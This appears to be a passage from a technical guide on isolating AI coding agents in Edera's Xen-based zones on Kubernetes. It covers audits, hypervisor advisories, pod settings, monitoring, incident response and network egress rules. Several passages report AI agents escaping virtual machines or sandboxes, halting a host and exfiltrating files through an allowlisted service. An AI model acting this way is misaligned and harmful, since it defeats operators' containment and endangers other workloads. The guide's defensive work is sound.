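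Stronger models have also appeared since Edera's trial. Mythos Preview outperformed Opus 4.6 on the container benchmark with the same token budget, but the trial doesn't show how Mythos Preview would do against a zone. The trial needs repeating with each new generation of models.

### The October 2025 audit

Trail of Bits, an independent security company, assessed Edera's isolation in October 2025. The reviewers examined whether an attacker with privileged access inside a zone could reach the host or another zone. Edera reports that the review took four engineer-weeks and found no high- or medium-severity vulnerabilities.

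Edera quotes the auditors as concluding that none of the issues they described would "directly allow an attacker to break out of a zone". The auditors evidently found some lesser issues, and "directly" leaves open whether an attacker could combine one of them with another flaw to break out. Edera provides the full report on request, and a buyer should get it to check which version and guest mode the auditors tested, whether they examined Xen as well as Edera's services, and what Edera did about the lesser findings.

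Four engineer-weeks is roughly 160 hours. To read Xen's 360,000 lines in that time, the reviewers would have had to read 2,250 lines an hour, with no time left for Edera's own code. They must have concentrated on the parts that seemed most likely to fail. That was sensible, but the review can't rule out subtle flaws in the code they examined, or any flaws in the rest.

In July 2026, for example, the Xen Project disclosed a flaw that may let an ordinary guest gain the privileges of the host. It affects every version from 4.2 onwards, so it was already in current versions of Xen when Trail of Bits did its work. Xen's own developers had missed it too, despite years of scrutiny.

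Since the audit, Edera has also added the network back end and the xenstore service written in Rust, as well as the KVM back end. A clean result for zones on Xen in 2025 is therefore no evidence about zones on KVM.

### A test of other virtual machines

Trail of Bits reports in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* that an AI agent escaped from a QEMU/KVM virtual machine in August 2026. The agent did not escape from Firecracker, but it did halt the host. The experiment did not include Edera. The result depended heavily on which virtual machine the agent faced, so Schneier (2026) is too broad when he says of this approach, in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, "It won't work".

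Edera's reply, *"Isolation" isn't a security property. It's a spectrum*, cites the test as support for a design without emulated devices and says the company has rewritten its file-sharing service in Rust.

The reply's weakness is that it relies on an argument about design where a test is needed. Edera writes that its default mode gives the guest almost nothing to attack, but two of the most serious Xen flaws of July 2026 were in the grant tables, which every zone uses. Rust also doesn't prevent mistakes in handling file paths, such as those Edera fixed that August. An agent can also do harm without escaping its zone, because crashing Xen stops every pod on the node.

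### What Xen's advisories show

Edera concedes that a hypervisor boundary holds only until someone finds an unknown flaw in the hypervisor. The Xen Project's security advisories give some idea of how often that happens. It issued 23 in 2023, 19 in 2024, 10 in 2025, and 32 in 2026 by 28 July.

Many of the advisories do not concern zones. Some affect HVM, a third kind of Xen guest besides PV and PVH, which imitates a complete PC with emulated devices. Others cover Arm processors or management software that Edera has replaced with its own. The table sorts the 42 advisories from January 2025 to 28 July 2026 by the part of the system they affect. The sorting is approximate because many of the titles are brief.

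| Where the flaw is | Advisories | Open to a PV zone? | Open to a PVH zone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant tables, event channels, xenstore and exception handling | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| A processor fault that corrupts cached instructions | 1 | Possibly | Possibly |
| Shadow paging, an older way to manage guest memory | 3 | Possibly | Not with hardware-assisted paging |
| Memory handling for HVM and PVH guests | 3 | No | Yes |
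| Locks on management operations | 2 | Only with an optional access-control module | Only with that module |
| Passed-through devices | 2 | Only if the zone has one | Only if the zone has one |
| Processor side channels | 4 | Yes, to read data | Yes, to read data |
| Emulated devices and Windows features of HVM guests | 7 | No | No |
| Arm, boot tools, management software and guest drivers | 12 | No | No |

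Excluding side channels and special set-ups, up to 12 of the 42 flaws were exploitable from an ordinary PV zone and up to 12 from a PVH zone, with nine in common. The count is therefore no reason to prefer either mode. The flaws also differ in severity. Four of the nine shared flaws concern xenstore and appear to let a guest disrupt that service without taking over the host. Whether these four affect a node depends on which xenstore service it runs.

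The most serious are two grant-table flaws from July. CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2026/VULN798* (2026), a bulletin from the French research network's security team, reproduces the Xen Project's warning that either may let an unprivileged guest gain the host's privileges. XSA-500 has no workaround, so an operator has to install the patch. XSA-501 can be exploited only from a guest with more than one virtual processor, and an operator can also avoid it by disabling the newer grant-table version. Both can affect PV and PVH guests.

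Each mode also has serious flaws of its own. For guests that use shadow paging, Xen Project's *x86* (2026), a June advisory, warns of privilege escalation and denial of service affecting the entire host. PVH guests were exposed to the flaw that Claude Opus 4.6 found in April and to a March flaw that GCVE's *CVE-2026-23554* (2026) scores at 7.8 out of 10.

Shadow paging matters to Edera because Edera usually uses PV mode. In July the Xen Project deprecated shadow paging because it decided that some of the feature's problems would take too much work to fix. A guest may be able to exploit those problems to halt the host. PVH guests avoid them by using hardware-assisted paging, but Xen can switch a PV guest to shadow paging at any time if the feature is present. An operator should ask Edera whether its build of Xen includes shadow paging.

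Fixes can cause new problems. In September, Xen Project's *x86* reported that the fix for a June flaw let some HVM guests with passed-through devices halt the host. Another September advisory, Xen Project's *Unconditionally do TLB flushing ahead of page scrubbing*, concerns only PV guests, which could alter a page of memory after Xen had erased it. This could let two cooperating guests exchange information. Xen's advisory numbers had reached at least 520 by 13 October, according to GCVE's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans Xen*.

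The jump in 2026 probably reflects more searching, some of it by AI models, and doesn't necessarily mean that Xen has become less safe. Each flaw that developers fix is one fewer for attackers to use. Readers also can't use the counts to rank hypervisors, because projects differ in what they report as a security flaw. An advisory describes what an attacker might be able to do, which is often more than anyone has demonstrated.

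The time it takes to patch is more useful to an operator than the count. The Xen Project published flaws on two dates between January and July, 9 June and 28 July, that might give a PV zone control of the host. A node that received each fix after 30 days was exposed to a published flaw for about 60 days, and a node that received each fix after three days was exposed for about six. For PVH there were three such dates, so the totals are about 90 and nine days. Fast patching shortens the time attackers have to use a published flaw, but it doesn't help against an attacker who finds the flaw before the Xen Project does.

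### Side channels

Moore and Zenla's threat model excludes side channels, through which a zone can leak data even if Xen works correctly. Two zones on the same node may share a processor core, taking turns on it or running at the same time on its two threads. One zone's work leaves traces in the core's caches and other internal stores, and an attacker in the other zone can time its own operations to infer some of what the first zone was doing. For example, if a program accesses different memory depending on whether a bit of its encryption key is 0 or 1, the timings may reveal parts of the key. Xen's memory checks can't prevent this because the attacker accesses only memory that its own zone is allowed to use.

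Some processor flaws leak data more directly. Zenbleed, made public in 2023, affects certain AMD processors and can expose data that one virtual machine left in a core's registers to another virtual machine on the same core. Xen received a workaround that year, but in October 2026 the project disclosed that a later change had reversed the condition that controls the workaround. Stack.watch's *Citrix Xen Citrix Xen Virtualization Software* records that Xen then applied it where it was unnecessary and left it off where it was needed. A node running a recent version of Xen could therefore still lack protection against Zenbleed.

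The threat from a side channel depends on the flaw and the pod. For another AMD flaw, which Xen addressed in April 2026, CIRCL reproduces a rating that includes a low confidentiality impact. The attacker also needs to share hardware with a pod that holds something valuable, and usually needs time to collect enough measurements. An agent that runs for days beside the same neighbours can meet these conditions more easily than a job that ends in minutes. An operator can keep valuable pods on other machines, and can also disable the second thread on each core, though this reduces speed. Disabling it prevents two zones from using a core at the same moment, but they can still take turns on it.

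### Tests that would change the estimate

Until better evidence exists, an owner should run the loss calculation with a range of values for *e*. On the node with 30 pods, raising *e* from 0.01 to 0.1 triples the expected loss, from 1.29 pods to 3.9. If the better option changes from a shared node to a separate machine within that range, the evidence for the boundary isn't strong enough to settle the choice.

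The most informative new test would be a larger version of Edera's model trial. Several current models should attack PV and PVH zones dozens of times, with published budgets and transcripts. As a control, some zones should run on an old build of Xen that lacks the July 2026 patches, without the models knowing which. If the models escape from the old build but not the patched one, their failures against the patched one are evidence that its boundary holds. If they escape from neither, the trial may have been too hard for them. People who don't work for Edera should run it on isolated machines.

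| Test | Would raise confidence | Would lower confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated trials with current models and a control | Escapes from the old build only | Any escape from the patched build |
| Live tests with a vulnerable guest kernel | The attacker controls that kernel and reaches nothing else | Access to the host or another zone |
| A new audit of Edera's services, including file sharing and the network back end | Full publication, with only minor findings | A flaw that gives a zone control of protect-daemon |
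| Dates on which Edera shipped past Xen fixes | Fixes within days of each advisory | Delays of weeks, or missing fixes |
| A check of which zones share processor cores | Untrusted zones never share a core with sensitive ones | Frequent sharing, or missing processor workarounds |

An owner can begin with the patch dates, which they can check without attacking the zone. The Xen Project publishes the date of every advisory and Edera publishes release notes, so the owner should be able to work out how long Edera took to release fixes for XSA-500 and XSA-501. The owner then has to add the time their own team took to replace the nodes, which may well be longer.

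## Configuring and running zones without weakening them

An operator can undo most of a zone's protection with one line in a pod specification. Edera says it "isolates the workload, not the configuration that created it", so if the specification gives the agent the host's disk, Edera connects the disk. Few of these mistakes cause an error message, so the operator has to look for them.

### Checking that the pod has a zone

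Kubernetes gives a pod a zone only if its specification names the `edera` runtime class. Without that line, the agent starts as an ordinary container and still works normally. The easiest check is to compare the pod's kernel version with the node's. In its guide to Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project for long-running agents, Edera runs `uname -r` inside the pod and compares the output with the kernel version that Kubernetes reports for the node. In the example, the node has 6.18.34-edera and the zone has 6.18.34. If the two match exactly, the agent is almost certainly using the node's kernel.

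### What Edera does with each pod setting

| Setting | What the pod asks for | What Edera does |
|---|---|---|
| `hostPath` | A directory on the host | Provides it |
| `hostNetwork` | The host's network interfaces | Rejects the pod |
| `hostPID` | A view of the host's processes | Ignores the setting and starts the pod |
| `hostIPC` | The host's shared memory and message queues | Ignores the setting and starts the pod |
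| `privileged` | Every capability and direct device access | Grants both, inside the zone |

The `hostPath` setting does the most damage. In Edera's own trial, a pod that mounted the host's whole disk could read the host's password hashes and change its system files from inside a zone, even though the hypervisor was working as designed. One Edera document allows `hostPath` for specific read-only directories, but Edera's security reference architecture says there is no safe way to use it with an untrusted workload. The stricter advice suits agents better, because a read-only mount of the wrong directory still exposes secrets.

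A rule against `hostPath` doesn't block two other ways to give a pod access to a directory on the node. A pod can claim a persistent volume, which is storage that an administrator defined separately, and that storage may itself be a directory on the node. Since version 1.12, Edera can also attach another host directory to a workload that is already running, after Kubernetes has approved its specification. An operator should therefore occasionally list the mounts inside a live zone and look for any that don't come from the specification.

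The two ignored settings take effect if somebody removes the runtime class, perhaps to find out why a build is slow. The pod then starts as an ordinary container that can see every process on the node. It is safer to refuse both settings from the start.

If the operator refuses privileged mode, an attacker has to exploit the guest kernel before trying the hypervisor's interfaces. Some agents ask for privileged mode because they build container images, and the operator can keep a short list of exceptions for them.

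### Admission control

An admission controller checks each request to create or change something in a cluster before Kubernetes stores it. Kubernetes' built-in controller for pods applies a standard profile, such as "baseline" or "restricted", to any namespace with the right label. Kyverno is a separate policy engine for rules that the profiles don't cover. EKS Workshop explains that it works with the Kubernetes API server and can modify requests as well as check them.

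Edera's hardening guide offers either the restricted profile or a ready-made Kyverno policy. The restricted profile is too strict for the coding agent in the running case because it bans root, which the agent needs to install system packages. The baseline profile permits root but still blocks host directories, host namespaces and privileged containers. Neither profile checks the runtime class, so the operator needs Kyverno or a similar tool to require agents to use zones.

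These rules have to be in place before the agents start, because admission control doesn't re-examine running pods. The operator also has to decide what happens when Kyverno is down. Zhao (2026), introducing a threat model for Kyverno, says Kyverno's most significant risks come from misconfiguration, not software flaws, and gives `failurePolicy: Ignore` as an example. With that setting, the API server accepts requests whenever Kyverno doesn't respond, so an attacker can wait for an outage or try to cause one. The alternative, `Fail`, blocks new pods until Kyverno recovers, which is inconvenient but the right choice for a cluster full of untrusted agents.

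Zhao also warns about policies from unverified sources. One command in Edera's guide applies the policy directly from the main branch of a public repository, which can change at any time. An operator should instead save a copy of the policy, review it, and apply the reviewed copy.

In a cluster that also has ordinary nodes, Edera suggests limiting the policy to the namespaces that use zones, so that it doesn't block legitimate node services elsewhere. This leaves a gap if pods from the exempt namespaces can run on Edera nodes. In Edera's *Security demonstration suite*, an ordinary pod with `hostPID` steals a password from another ordinary pod, then fails to find the victim once the victim runs in a zone. The test shows that the zone hides its processes from a neighbour, but not that the zone is safe from that neighbour, because a privileged pod with access to the host's processes can usually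 become root in the control domain. The operator should keep such pods off the agents' nodes, for example with a taint, a Kubernetes setting on a node that repels pods without explicit permission to run there.

Edera's repository includes a command that tests the policy with a dry run, in which the API server applies the rules but creates nothing. A dry run is the right test because a real `hostNetwork` pod would fail on an Edera node even without the policy. The command tries only `hostPath` and `hostNetwork`, so the operator should add tests for privileged mode, the two ignored settings and a missing runtime class. If the API server accepts any of these test pods, a rule is missing.

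### Who may create pods

Admission control limits what anyone can create, and Kubernetes' role-based access control controls who can create it. An agent with permission to create pods can request a second pod with access that its own pod lacks, so it doesn't need to break out of its zone. The new pod might mount another secret from the same namespace, use a more powerful service account or run as an ordinary container on the shared kernel. If the admission rules are weak, it might also mount the host's files.

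Edera's guide uses `kubectl auth can-i create pods`, run on behalf of each service account, to check for this permission. A "no" means the account can't create pods directly, but it may still be able to create them indirectly. Kubernetes also creates pods from other objects, such as Deployments and Jobs, and Agent Sandbox creates them from its Sandbox objects. The operator should therefore check whether the account can create each of these kinds of object too.

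Most coding agents never need to create pods. Edera's introduction to agent sandboxing seems to support letting agents do so, since it lists managing workloads among the things a fully autonomous agent needs and argues that nobody can write a list of permitted actions for such an agent. That argument is reasonable for shell commands inside the zone, which vary from task to task, but weaker for creating pods, which is a single power. An agent that has to launch test jobs can send a request to a small service outside its pod. The service then starts the job from a fixed template that the agent can't edit.

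Users can also create zones without going through Kubernetes. Edera warns that anyone who can use its command-line tool or protect-daemon's socket, the local connection point through which programs send the daemon commands, can start a zone with any host directory mounted. The containerd project treats access to its own socket as equivalent to root, and access to Edera's socket should be treated the same way. Edera notes that version 1.11 added a third route, an interface that lets Docker tools create and manage zones. None of these routes passes through admission control, so only infrastructure staff should be able to log in to the control domain.

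### The agent's manifest, line by line

Edera's *YOLO Mode For AI Agents Without the YOLO* presents a zone as two extra lines in an ordinary pod specification. Those lines set the runtime and the kernel but leave the Kubernetes token and the default capabilities in place. The hardened example in the security reference architecture removes both. The table lists that example's main settings and adds a memory limit.

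| Line | What it does | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| `runtimeClassName: edera` | Starts the pod in a zone | `uname -r` prints the node's kernel version |
| `automountServiceAccountToken: false` | Keeps the Kubernetes token out of the pod | A token file under `/run/secrets/kubernetes.io` |
| `privileged: false` | Withholds the Xen and memory devices | Xen device files inside the container |
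| `capabilities: drop: ["ALL"]` | Removes the separate powers of root | `capsh --print` lists capabilities |
| `runAsNonRoot: true` | Refuses to start the agent as root | `id` prints user 0 |
| `readOnlyRootFilesystem: true` | Prevents changes to the image's files | Root can create a file in `/usr` |
| `restartPolicy: Never` | Leaves a stopped agent stopped | The pod's restart count rises |
| `resources.limits.memory` | Sets the zone's maximum memory | Large builds die at about 1 GB |

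The token line is the most useful setting after the runtime class. Without a token, the agent can't make requests to Kubernetes as the pod's service account, so a mistake in that account's permissions matters much less.

The guest kernel enforces the settings for capabilities, users and the file system, so an attacker who takes over that kernel can ignore them. Even with a read-only root file system, an attacker can leave files in the writable directories that any working agent needs, so Edera's claim that the read-only root prevents persistence inside the zone is too strong.

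The coding agent in the running case can't do its job under the full set. Its owner could put the compilers and system packages into the image and provide temporary writable volumes for the repository, package caches and `/tmp`. The agent can then install ordinary project libraries without root. If it must install system packages while it runs, the owner has to remove the read-only and non-root lines and restore a few capabilities, because package managers change who owns files. Losing those lines is acceptable because the zone boundary doesn't depend on them. The runtime, token and privileged lines should stay.

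An automatic restart would give a compromised agent another chance and could erase traces of the first attempt. `restartPolicy: Never` doesn't prevent this if a Kubernetes Job manages the pod, because the Job creates a new pod after a failure. The Job's retry limit should therefore be zero.

With restarts disabled, an agent that runs out of memory stops. Edera uses the container's memory limit as the zone's maximum. If no limit is set, the zone gets at most 1,024 MB, even if the pod requested more. If agents stop during builds because they run out of memory, the owner should raise the limit and leave restarts off.

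Many specifications also name a seccomp or AppArmor profile to restrict what the program may do. Before version 1.11, Edera could silently drop a seccomp profile. It now applies both kinds of profile inside the zone and enforces read-only volume mounts there too. On a node running an older version, listing a profile in the specification doesn't guarantee that it is enforced.

### Patching on two clocks

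The guest kernel and the hypervisor need separate patching schedules. An operator can give one workload a new guest kernel without changing its neighbours, and the fix takes effect when the workload's next zone boots. A Xen fix requires a new node image and replacing every node.

Since version 1.11, operators have selected guest kernels by name. Edera's *Selecting a zone kernel variant* explains that the operator links a name to a kernel image in the daemon's configuration file and restarts the daemon. Pods can then reference that name. An older annotation that points directly to an image still works, but Edera has deprecated it and plans to remove it. The agent example in the security reference architecture still uses the old annotation, so operators who copy it should replace that line.

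Each node has its own configuration file, so the same name can select different kernels on two nodes. The operator should check which kernel booted. In Edera's article on running Claude Code, the specification lists kernel 6.15, but the output from inside the zone shows 6.18.6. The two samples may come from different runs. On a live system, a mismatch like that would mean the operator doesn't know which flaws the kernel has.

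The operator also has to choose between a fixed ("pinned") kernel version and a rolling tag such as `latest`. Edera's reference architecture uses `latest` so that patches arrive automatically. Its hardening guide recommends pinning and warns that a rolling kernel may break workloads that depend closely on one version. A rolling tag would also spread a bad kernel release to every new zone. But a pinned kernel that nobody updates accumulates known flaws, and it can also limit monitoring. In one earlier release, Edera could stream monitoring events only from zone kernels 6.16 or newer, so anyone who had pinned an older one lost those events.

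For most owners, the best arrangement is to pin the kernel and make someone responsible for updating it within days of a security fix, after a trial on one node. The pin should use a digest, a fingerprint of the image's exact contents, because whoever controls the registry can move a version tag to a different image. containerd's *operator guidelines* recommend digests for container images for this reason. Neither a digest nor a tag updates a running zone, so an agent that runs for three weeks keeps the kernel it started with.

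The operator has to read both the Xen Project's advisories and Edera's release notes for the hypervisor, because some advisories don't apply to Edera. In the notes for version 1.12.1, for example, Edera states that XSA-512 and XSA-513 don't affect the product, so nobody needs to replace nodes for them. The node's base operating system has its own fixes, and Edera says the cloud provider is responsible for these in Edera's machine images.

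Replacing a node ends the zones on it, so the operator can first stop new agents from starting there and let the current ones finish. This is easy for tasks that take an hour but awkward for sessions that last for weeks. The operator can find missed patches by comparing the build date of each node's image with the date of the latest fix that applies to it.

### Monitoring from outside the guest

Falco is an open-source tool that monitors system calls and raises an alert when one matches a rule. Standard Falco on the host can't monitor a zone's system calls, because they go to the guest kernel.

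Edera supplies a Falco plugin to restore that view. The plugin gets a list of running zones from protect-daemon and sends each zone a message over IDM, the channel between zones and the host. A program in the zone then loads eBPF probes, which are small pieces of monitoring code that run in the guest kernel. It also records which threads are already running and which files are already open. The probes stream events back over the same channel, and Falco applies its rules in the control domain.

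In the recommended setting, the zones send every type of event Falco supports, but there are no ready-made rules for these events, so an operator who only installs the plugin will get no useful alerts. In a simple test from Edera's demonstration suite, the operator runs a harmless command in a test pod and waits for the alert. If no alert arrives, the probes, the plugin or the rules aren't working.

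Rules for an agent should focus on actions it has no reason to take. A coding agent starts thousands of processes, so an alert for each one is noise. Opening a Xen device, mounting another shared host directory or connecting to the kubelet is much more suspicious. Some of Edera's sample rules need adjustment. For example, the one for outbound connections covers only IPv4, so it would miss IPv6 connections. Rules also can't refer to user names yet, and each alert identifies the zone by a long ID that somebody has to match to a pod.

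Installing Falco through Kubernetes can create a new weakness because it gives Falco's pod a writable mount of Edera's state directory on the host. That directory contains the daemon's socket and plain-text copies of the secrets mounted into the node's zones, so an attacker who took over the Falco pod could take over the node. The pod also needs an exemption from the rule against `hostPath`. For strict production environments, Edera recommends installing Falco directly on the node, which avoids both problems.

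However the plugin is installed, its probes run in the guest kernel, so an attacker who controls that kernel can disable them or send false events. In Edera's *Workload identity with SPIFFE and SPIRE*, the SPIRE server avoids a similar problem by using protect-daemon, not the zone itself, to verify that a zone is genuine.

Monitoring should include signals from outside the zone. The security reference architecture lists unusual activity on the hypervisor and file-sharing interfaces, repeated crashes or restarts of a zone, and attempts to reach the node's own network ports.

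These signals give less detail about what the attacker is doing, but an attacker in the guest can't erase them without first escaping it. Comparing the two sources also helps show when the probes are faulty or somebody has disabled them, such as when a zone is using a lot of processor time but its probes have stopped reporting.

### One task per zone

An attacker who takes over a long-lived agent can wait for the next repository or secret. Edera addresses this by using a separate zone for each task. The platform creates the zone with only that task's input, runs the agent, copies out the result and destroys the zone.

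Destroying the zone removes everything inside it, but the result survives. In the running case, the result is a source code change, which may contain a back door and needs review like any other untrusted contribution. An attack can also pass from one task to the next through shared storage, such as a package cache that every new zone mounts. Agent Sandbox is designed for agents that keep their workspace between sessions, so it gives up much of the protection of destroying the zone in return for convenience. An operator can spot the problem by looking for writable volumes shared by consecutive tasks.

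Zone forking, an Early Access feature in Edera, makes short-lived zones less work to create by copying one that has already started. Since version 1.12, the copy includes running programs and their session state. If the platform forks a zone that has already done work, the copy inherits any malware in that zone and any secrets in its memory. The zone being copied should therefore never have received a task or a secret.

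### Responding to a suspected escape

Edera gives conflicting advice on how to respond to a compromised agent. Its article on Claude Code says to delete the pod, and adds that there is no shared kernel state to investigate. Its security reference architecture says not to delete the pod immediately, because the state of the zone is evidence.

The right response depends on what the attacker did. If an agent has misused its API key or damaged its own repository, the operator can save the logs, delete the pod and keep the node. But the operator often doesn't know at first whether the attacker got out, and deleting the pod destroys much of what would answer that question. When an escape is possible, the operator should work in this order:

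1. Stop Kubernetes from placing new pods on the node, and cut off the suspect pod's network access without stopping the pod. Revoke its credentials from another machine.
2. Save the zone's xenstore entries, its console logs, a record of its messages to the host and any files it wrote to shared volumes. The messages can contain secrets, so the evidence needs protection too.
3. Look in Edera's state directory on the host for unexpected files outside the zone's own folder.
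4. Copy the node's disk through the cloud provider, then move the remaining workloads elsewhere and terminate the node. Never return it to service.

Edera's instructions don't include the first step or the disk copy. Without the first step, the attacker could keep sending out data while the operator collects evidence. The disk copy is needed because terminating a cloud machine often deletes its disk. The order also matters because the usual Kubernetes command for emptying a node evicts the suspect pod along with the others.

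A clean result in the third step doesn't prove the attacker stayed inside the zone. An attacker who reached the control domain could delete files there or alter the tools the operator is using to look for them. Edera therefore tells operators to retire the node even if they only suspect an escape. Replacing one node is a minor disruption compared with running other teams' workloads on a machine an attacker may control.

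## Restricting what a contained agent can reach over the network

A separate kernel does not change which network addresses an agent can reach. A database that accepts connections from any pod in the cluster also accepts them from a zone. By default, a zone can contact other pods, services on its node, the cloud's metadata address and the internet, so Edera calls network policy mandatory in its security reference architecture.

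However, Edera says on its agent sandboxing page that a zone protects against lateral movement, in which an attacker spreads from one system to the next, because the agent has "No access to other pods or the host". In its introduction to zones, Edera goes further and says they eliminate lateral movement attacks. In its more precise security model, Edera promises that a workload cannot reach another zone's processes, file system or memory, but adds that it does not filter network traffic between zones. The agent page is therefore right about memory and processes but wrong about the network. If a neighbouring pod runs a database without a password, the agent can read it from a zone as easily as from a container.

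### Where a rule has to sit

A packet from the coding agent leaves the zone through the network back end, which normally runs in the control domain, and reaches a virtual interface used only by that zone. The node's kernel then routes it to the physical network card, and the cloud's network carries it from there. In Kubernetes, the cluster's network plug-in also applies any filtering rules. Edera has tested the Cilium, Flannel, AWS VPC-CNI and ipvlan plug-ins.

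An operator can filter the packet at several points along this path. The table shows who could remove the rule at each one.

| Where the rule is | From an ordinary container | From a zone |
|---|---|---|
| In the pod, such as a firewall rule, proxy setting or filtering sidecar | Root with enough capabilities, or an attacker with a kernel exploit | Root with enough capabilities, or an attacker who controls the guest kernel |
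| On the node | An attacker with a kernel exploit | An attacker who escapes the zone |
| In the cloud's firewall or on a separate gateway | An attacker who can change the cloud's network settings or take over the gateway | The same |

A zone protects network rules on the node better than a container does. The kernel that filters an ordinary container's packets also handles its system calls, so an attacker who exploits that kernel can delete the rules. In a zone, the same exploit gives the attacker control of only the guest kernel, and a different kernel still filters packets leaving the zone.

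A network rule enforced outside a virtual machine can stop an agent that has root inside it. In a technical report on an incident in July 2026, OpenAI describes an agent that became root on the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection, but the agent later got out through a service it had permission to use. Anthropic relies on the same principle in Claude Cowork, where two of the virtual machine's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the guest kernel. Anthropic says these two would still work if an agent became root.

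Some network tools can also filter by URL path or domain name. If the tool puts its filter in a sidecar, as Istio traditionally does, an attacker with root may be able to bypass the filter. A filter on the node or in another pod doesn't have this weakness.

Without Kubernetes, the operator writes the rules in nftables, Linux's packet filter, but Edera's sample filters may not work as written. Edera automatically inserts rules at the start of the host's forwarding chain to accept all traffic from a zone's interface, and the sample filters go at the end of that chain. An accepted packet skips the rest of the chain, so if the host has the rules in that order, the filters never apply to the zone's traffic. The operator should put the filters before the accept rules and test that they block the intended traffic.

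The examples have three other gaps:

- They cover only IPv4, although Edera also gives zones IPv6 addresses.
- One recognises zone traffic by its source address, which root in the zone can falsify. It is safer to match the interface, because the host controls it.
- Packets addressed to the host itself do not pass through the forwarding chain, so rules that protect the host's SSH service belong in the input chain.

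A zone with a passed-through network card bypasses all the node's rules, leaving only filters further along the path.

### An egress policy for the coding agent

The agent in the running case needs to reach the package mirror, the model company and a DNS service, which turns names into addresses. It doesn't need to contact the code host, because it works on a copy of the repository and the platform can collect the finished change.

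A Kubernetes NetworkPolicy lists the connections that selected pods may open or accept. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* explains that policies can only add permissions. Once any policy covers a pod's egress, or outgoing traffic, the pod may open only the connections that some policy allows. These two policies suit the running case:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
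  name: deny-all
  namespace: coding-agent
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes:
  - Ingress
  - Egress
---
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: agent-egress
  namespace: coding-agent
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels:
      network: agent
  policyTypes:
  - Egress
  egress:
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: kube-system
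      podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          k8s-app: kube-dns
    ports:
    - protocol: UDP
      port: 53
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 53
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: package-mirror
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: model-proxy
    ports:
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 8443
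```

By default, the `deny-all` policy blocks all traffic to and from every pod in the agent's namespace. The `agent-egress` policy adds exceptions for pods with the label `network: agent`. If the operator suspects a pod, removing its label revokes those exceptions. Connections that are already open may continue, because Kubernetes leaves it to the network plug-in whether to end them, so the operator should also block the zone's interface on the node.

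A default-deny policy also blocks DNS. Edera's sample policy restores it by allowing port 53 on every pod in the cluster, which is far more than the agent needs. The policy above allows only the pods that provide the cluster's DNS. Adding a hyphen before its inner `podSelector` would turn one condition into two alternatives and open port 53 on every pod in `kube-system`. Edera's sample also lets all pods in a namespace contact one another, so a hijacked agent could attack the other agents there.

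The package mirror has its own namespace, and the agent can reach it on one port. The port in the example should match the one the mirror's pods listen on. The mirror needs its own egress policy, because an agent that takes it over gains the mirror's network access.

A NetworkPolicy works with addresses and ports, so it cannot allow the model company by its domain name. The owner could list the company's addresses, but they may change, and other services may share them. Edera's guide to networking without Kubernetes describes a filtering proxy as the sturdier option, which also works here. The proxy runs in its own pod, outside the agent's zone, and may connect only to the model company. The owner has to configure the agent to use the proxy, because a NetworkPolicy can't redirect traffic. If an attacker removes that setting, the agent's direct connections fail.

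In its hardening guide, Edera writes that the default deny "blocks node ports automatically" and that no further rules are needed. But according to the Kubernetes documentation, a pod and the node it runs on can always exchange traffic, whatever their addresses. On an Edera node, that traffic leads to the control domain, where the kubelet listens on port 10250 and SSH usually listens on port 22. Edera's claim holds for other nodes if the plug-in enforces the policy. Some plug-ins may also block a pod's connections to its own node, but the standard does not guarantee this. Edera's sample manifest includes a line about denying access to the kubelet and SSH, but the line is a comment and has no effect.

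Tigera, which makes the Calico network plug-in, similarly warns in *What you can't do with Kubernetes network policies unless you use Calico* that network policies primarily apply to pods and that nodes need protection too. On the node, the operator can add a firewall rule that drops new connections from zones to ports 22, 6443, 10249, 10250 and 10255. The rule should allow replies, because the kubelet connects to pods to check their health.

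Kubernetes accepts and stores a network policy even if the cluster's network plug-in does not enforce it, but the policy then has no effect. Flannel, one of the four plug-ins Edera has tested, does not support network policies, according to KodeKloud's course notes. Edera's default-deny policy would block nothing on a cluster that uses Flannel without separate policy enforcement.

The default deny should also cover the metadata address, 169.254.169.254 on the large clouds. A later rule that allows the whole internet (`0.0.0.0/0`) would include it unless the operator adds an exception. Edera mentions a second barrier for AWS, the hop limit of the newer metadata service. A caller needs a token from that service before it can get credentials. With a hop limit of one, the reply carrying the token reaches the node but expires before the node can route it to a pod. Root in the zone can't change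 the limit, because the metadata service sets it. The operator also has to turn off the older version, which requires no token.

The policies should be in place before the first agent starts, because a pod may run unprotected until the plug-in has processed a new policy. Kubernetes guarantees filtering only for TCP, UDP and SCTP, which carry most ordinary traffic. The plug-in determines whether the agent can send ICMP, the protocol behind ping.

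The owner should then test the result as root from inside a zone. Connections to these destinations should fail over both IPv4 and IPv6:

- the kubelet's port on the agent's own node and on another node
- the Kubernetes API and the metadata address
- a pod in another namespace
- a public website and an outside address that answers ping

DNS, the mirror and the model proxy should still work. The operator also needs a way to see blocked connections. Edera's monitoring advice relies on "NetworkPolicy audit logs", but according to the Kubernetes documentation, network policies cannot log connections. The logs have to come from the network plug-in or the node's firewall.

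### What gets through an allowlist

The network policy limits where the agent can connect, but the agent can still misuse the services it is allowed to reach. After a file upload from Claude Cowork went through an approved address, Anthropic concluded that allowing a domain grants access to every function available there.

Anthropic stopped such uploads with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session token issued to that virtual machine, so an upload with the attacker's key now fails. The proxy also blocks request headers that would make a server fetch something on the agent's behalf, because the agent could use an allowed service that fetches arbitrary addresses to reach those outside the allowlist. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. This placement is a weakness if an attacker gains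 root access to the virtual machine.

In the running case, the model proxy can make the same check from outside the zone. To do so, it has to decrypt the agent's requests, so the agent's image must trust a certificate that the owner created for the proxy. A proxy that checks only the domain name would have let the Cowork upload through.

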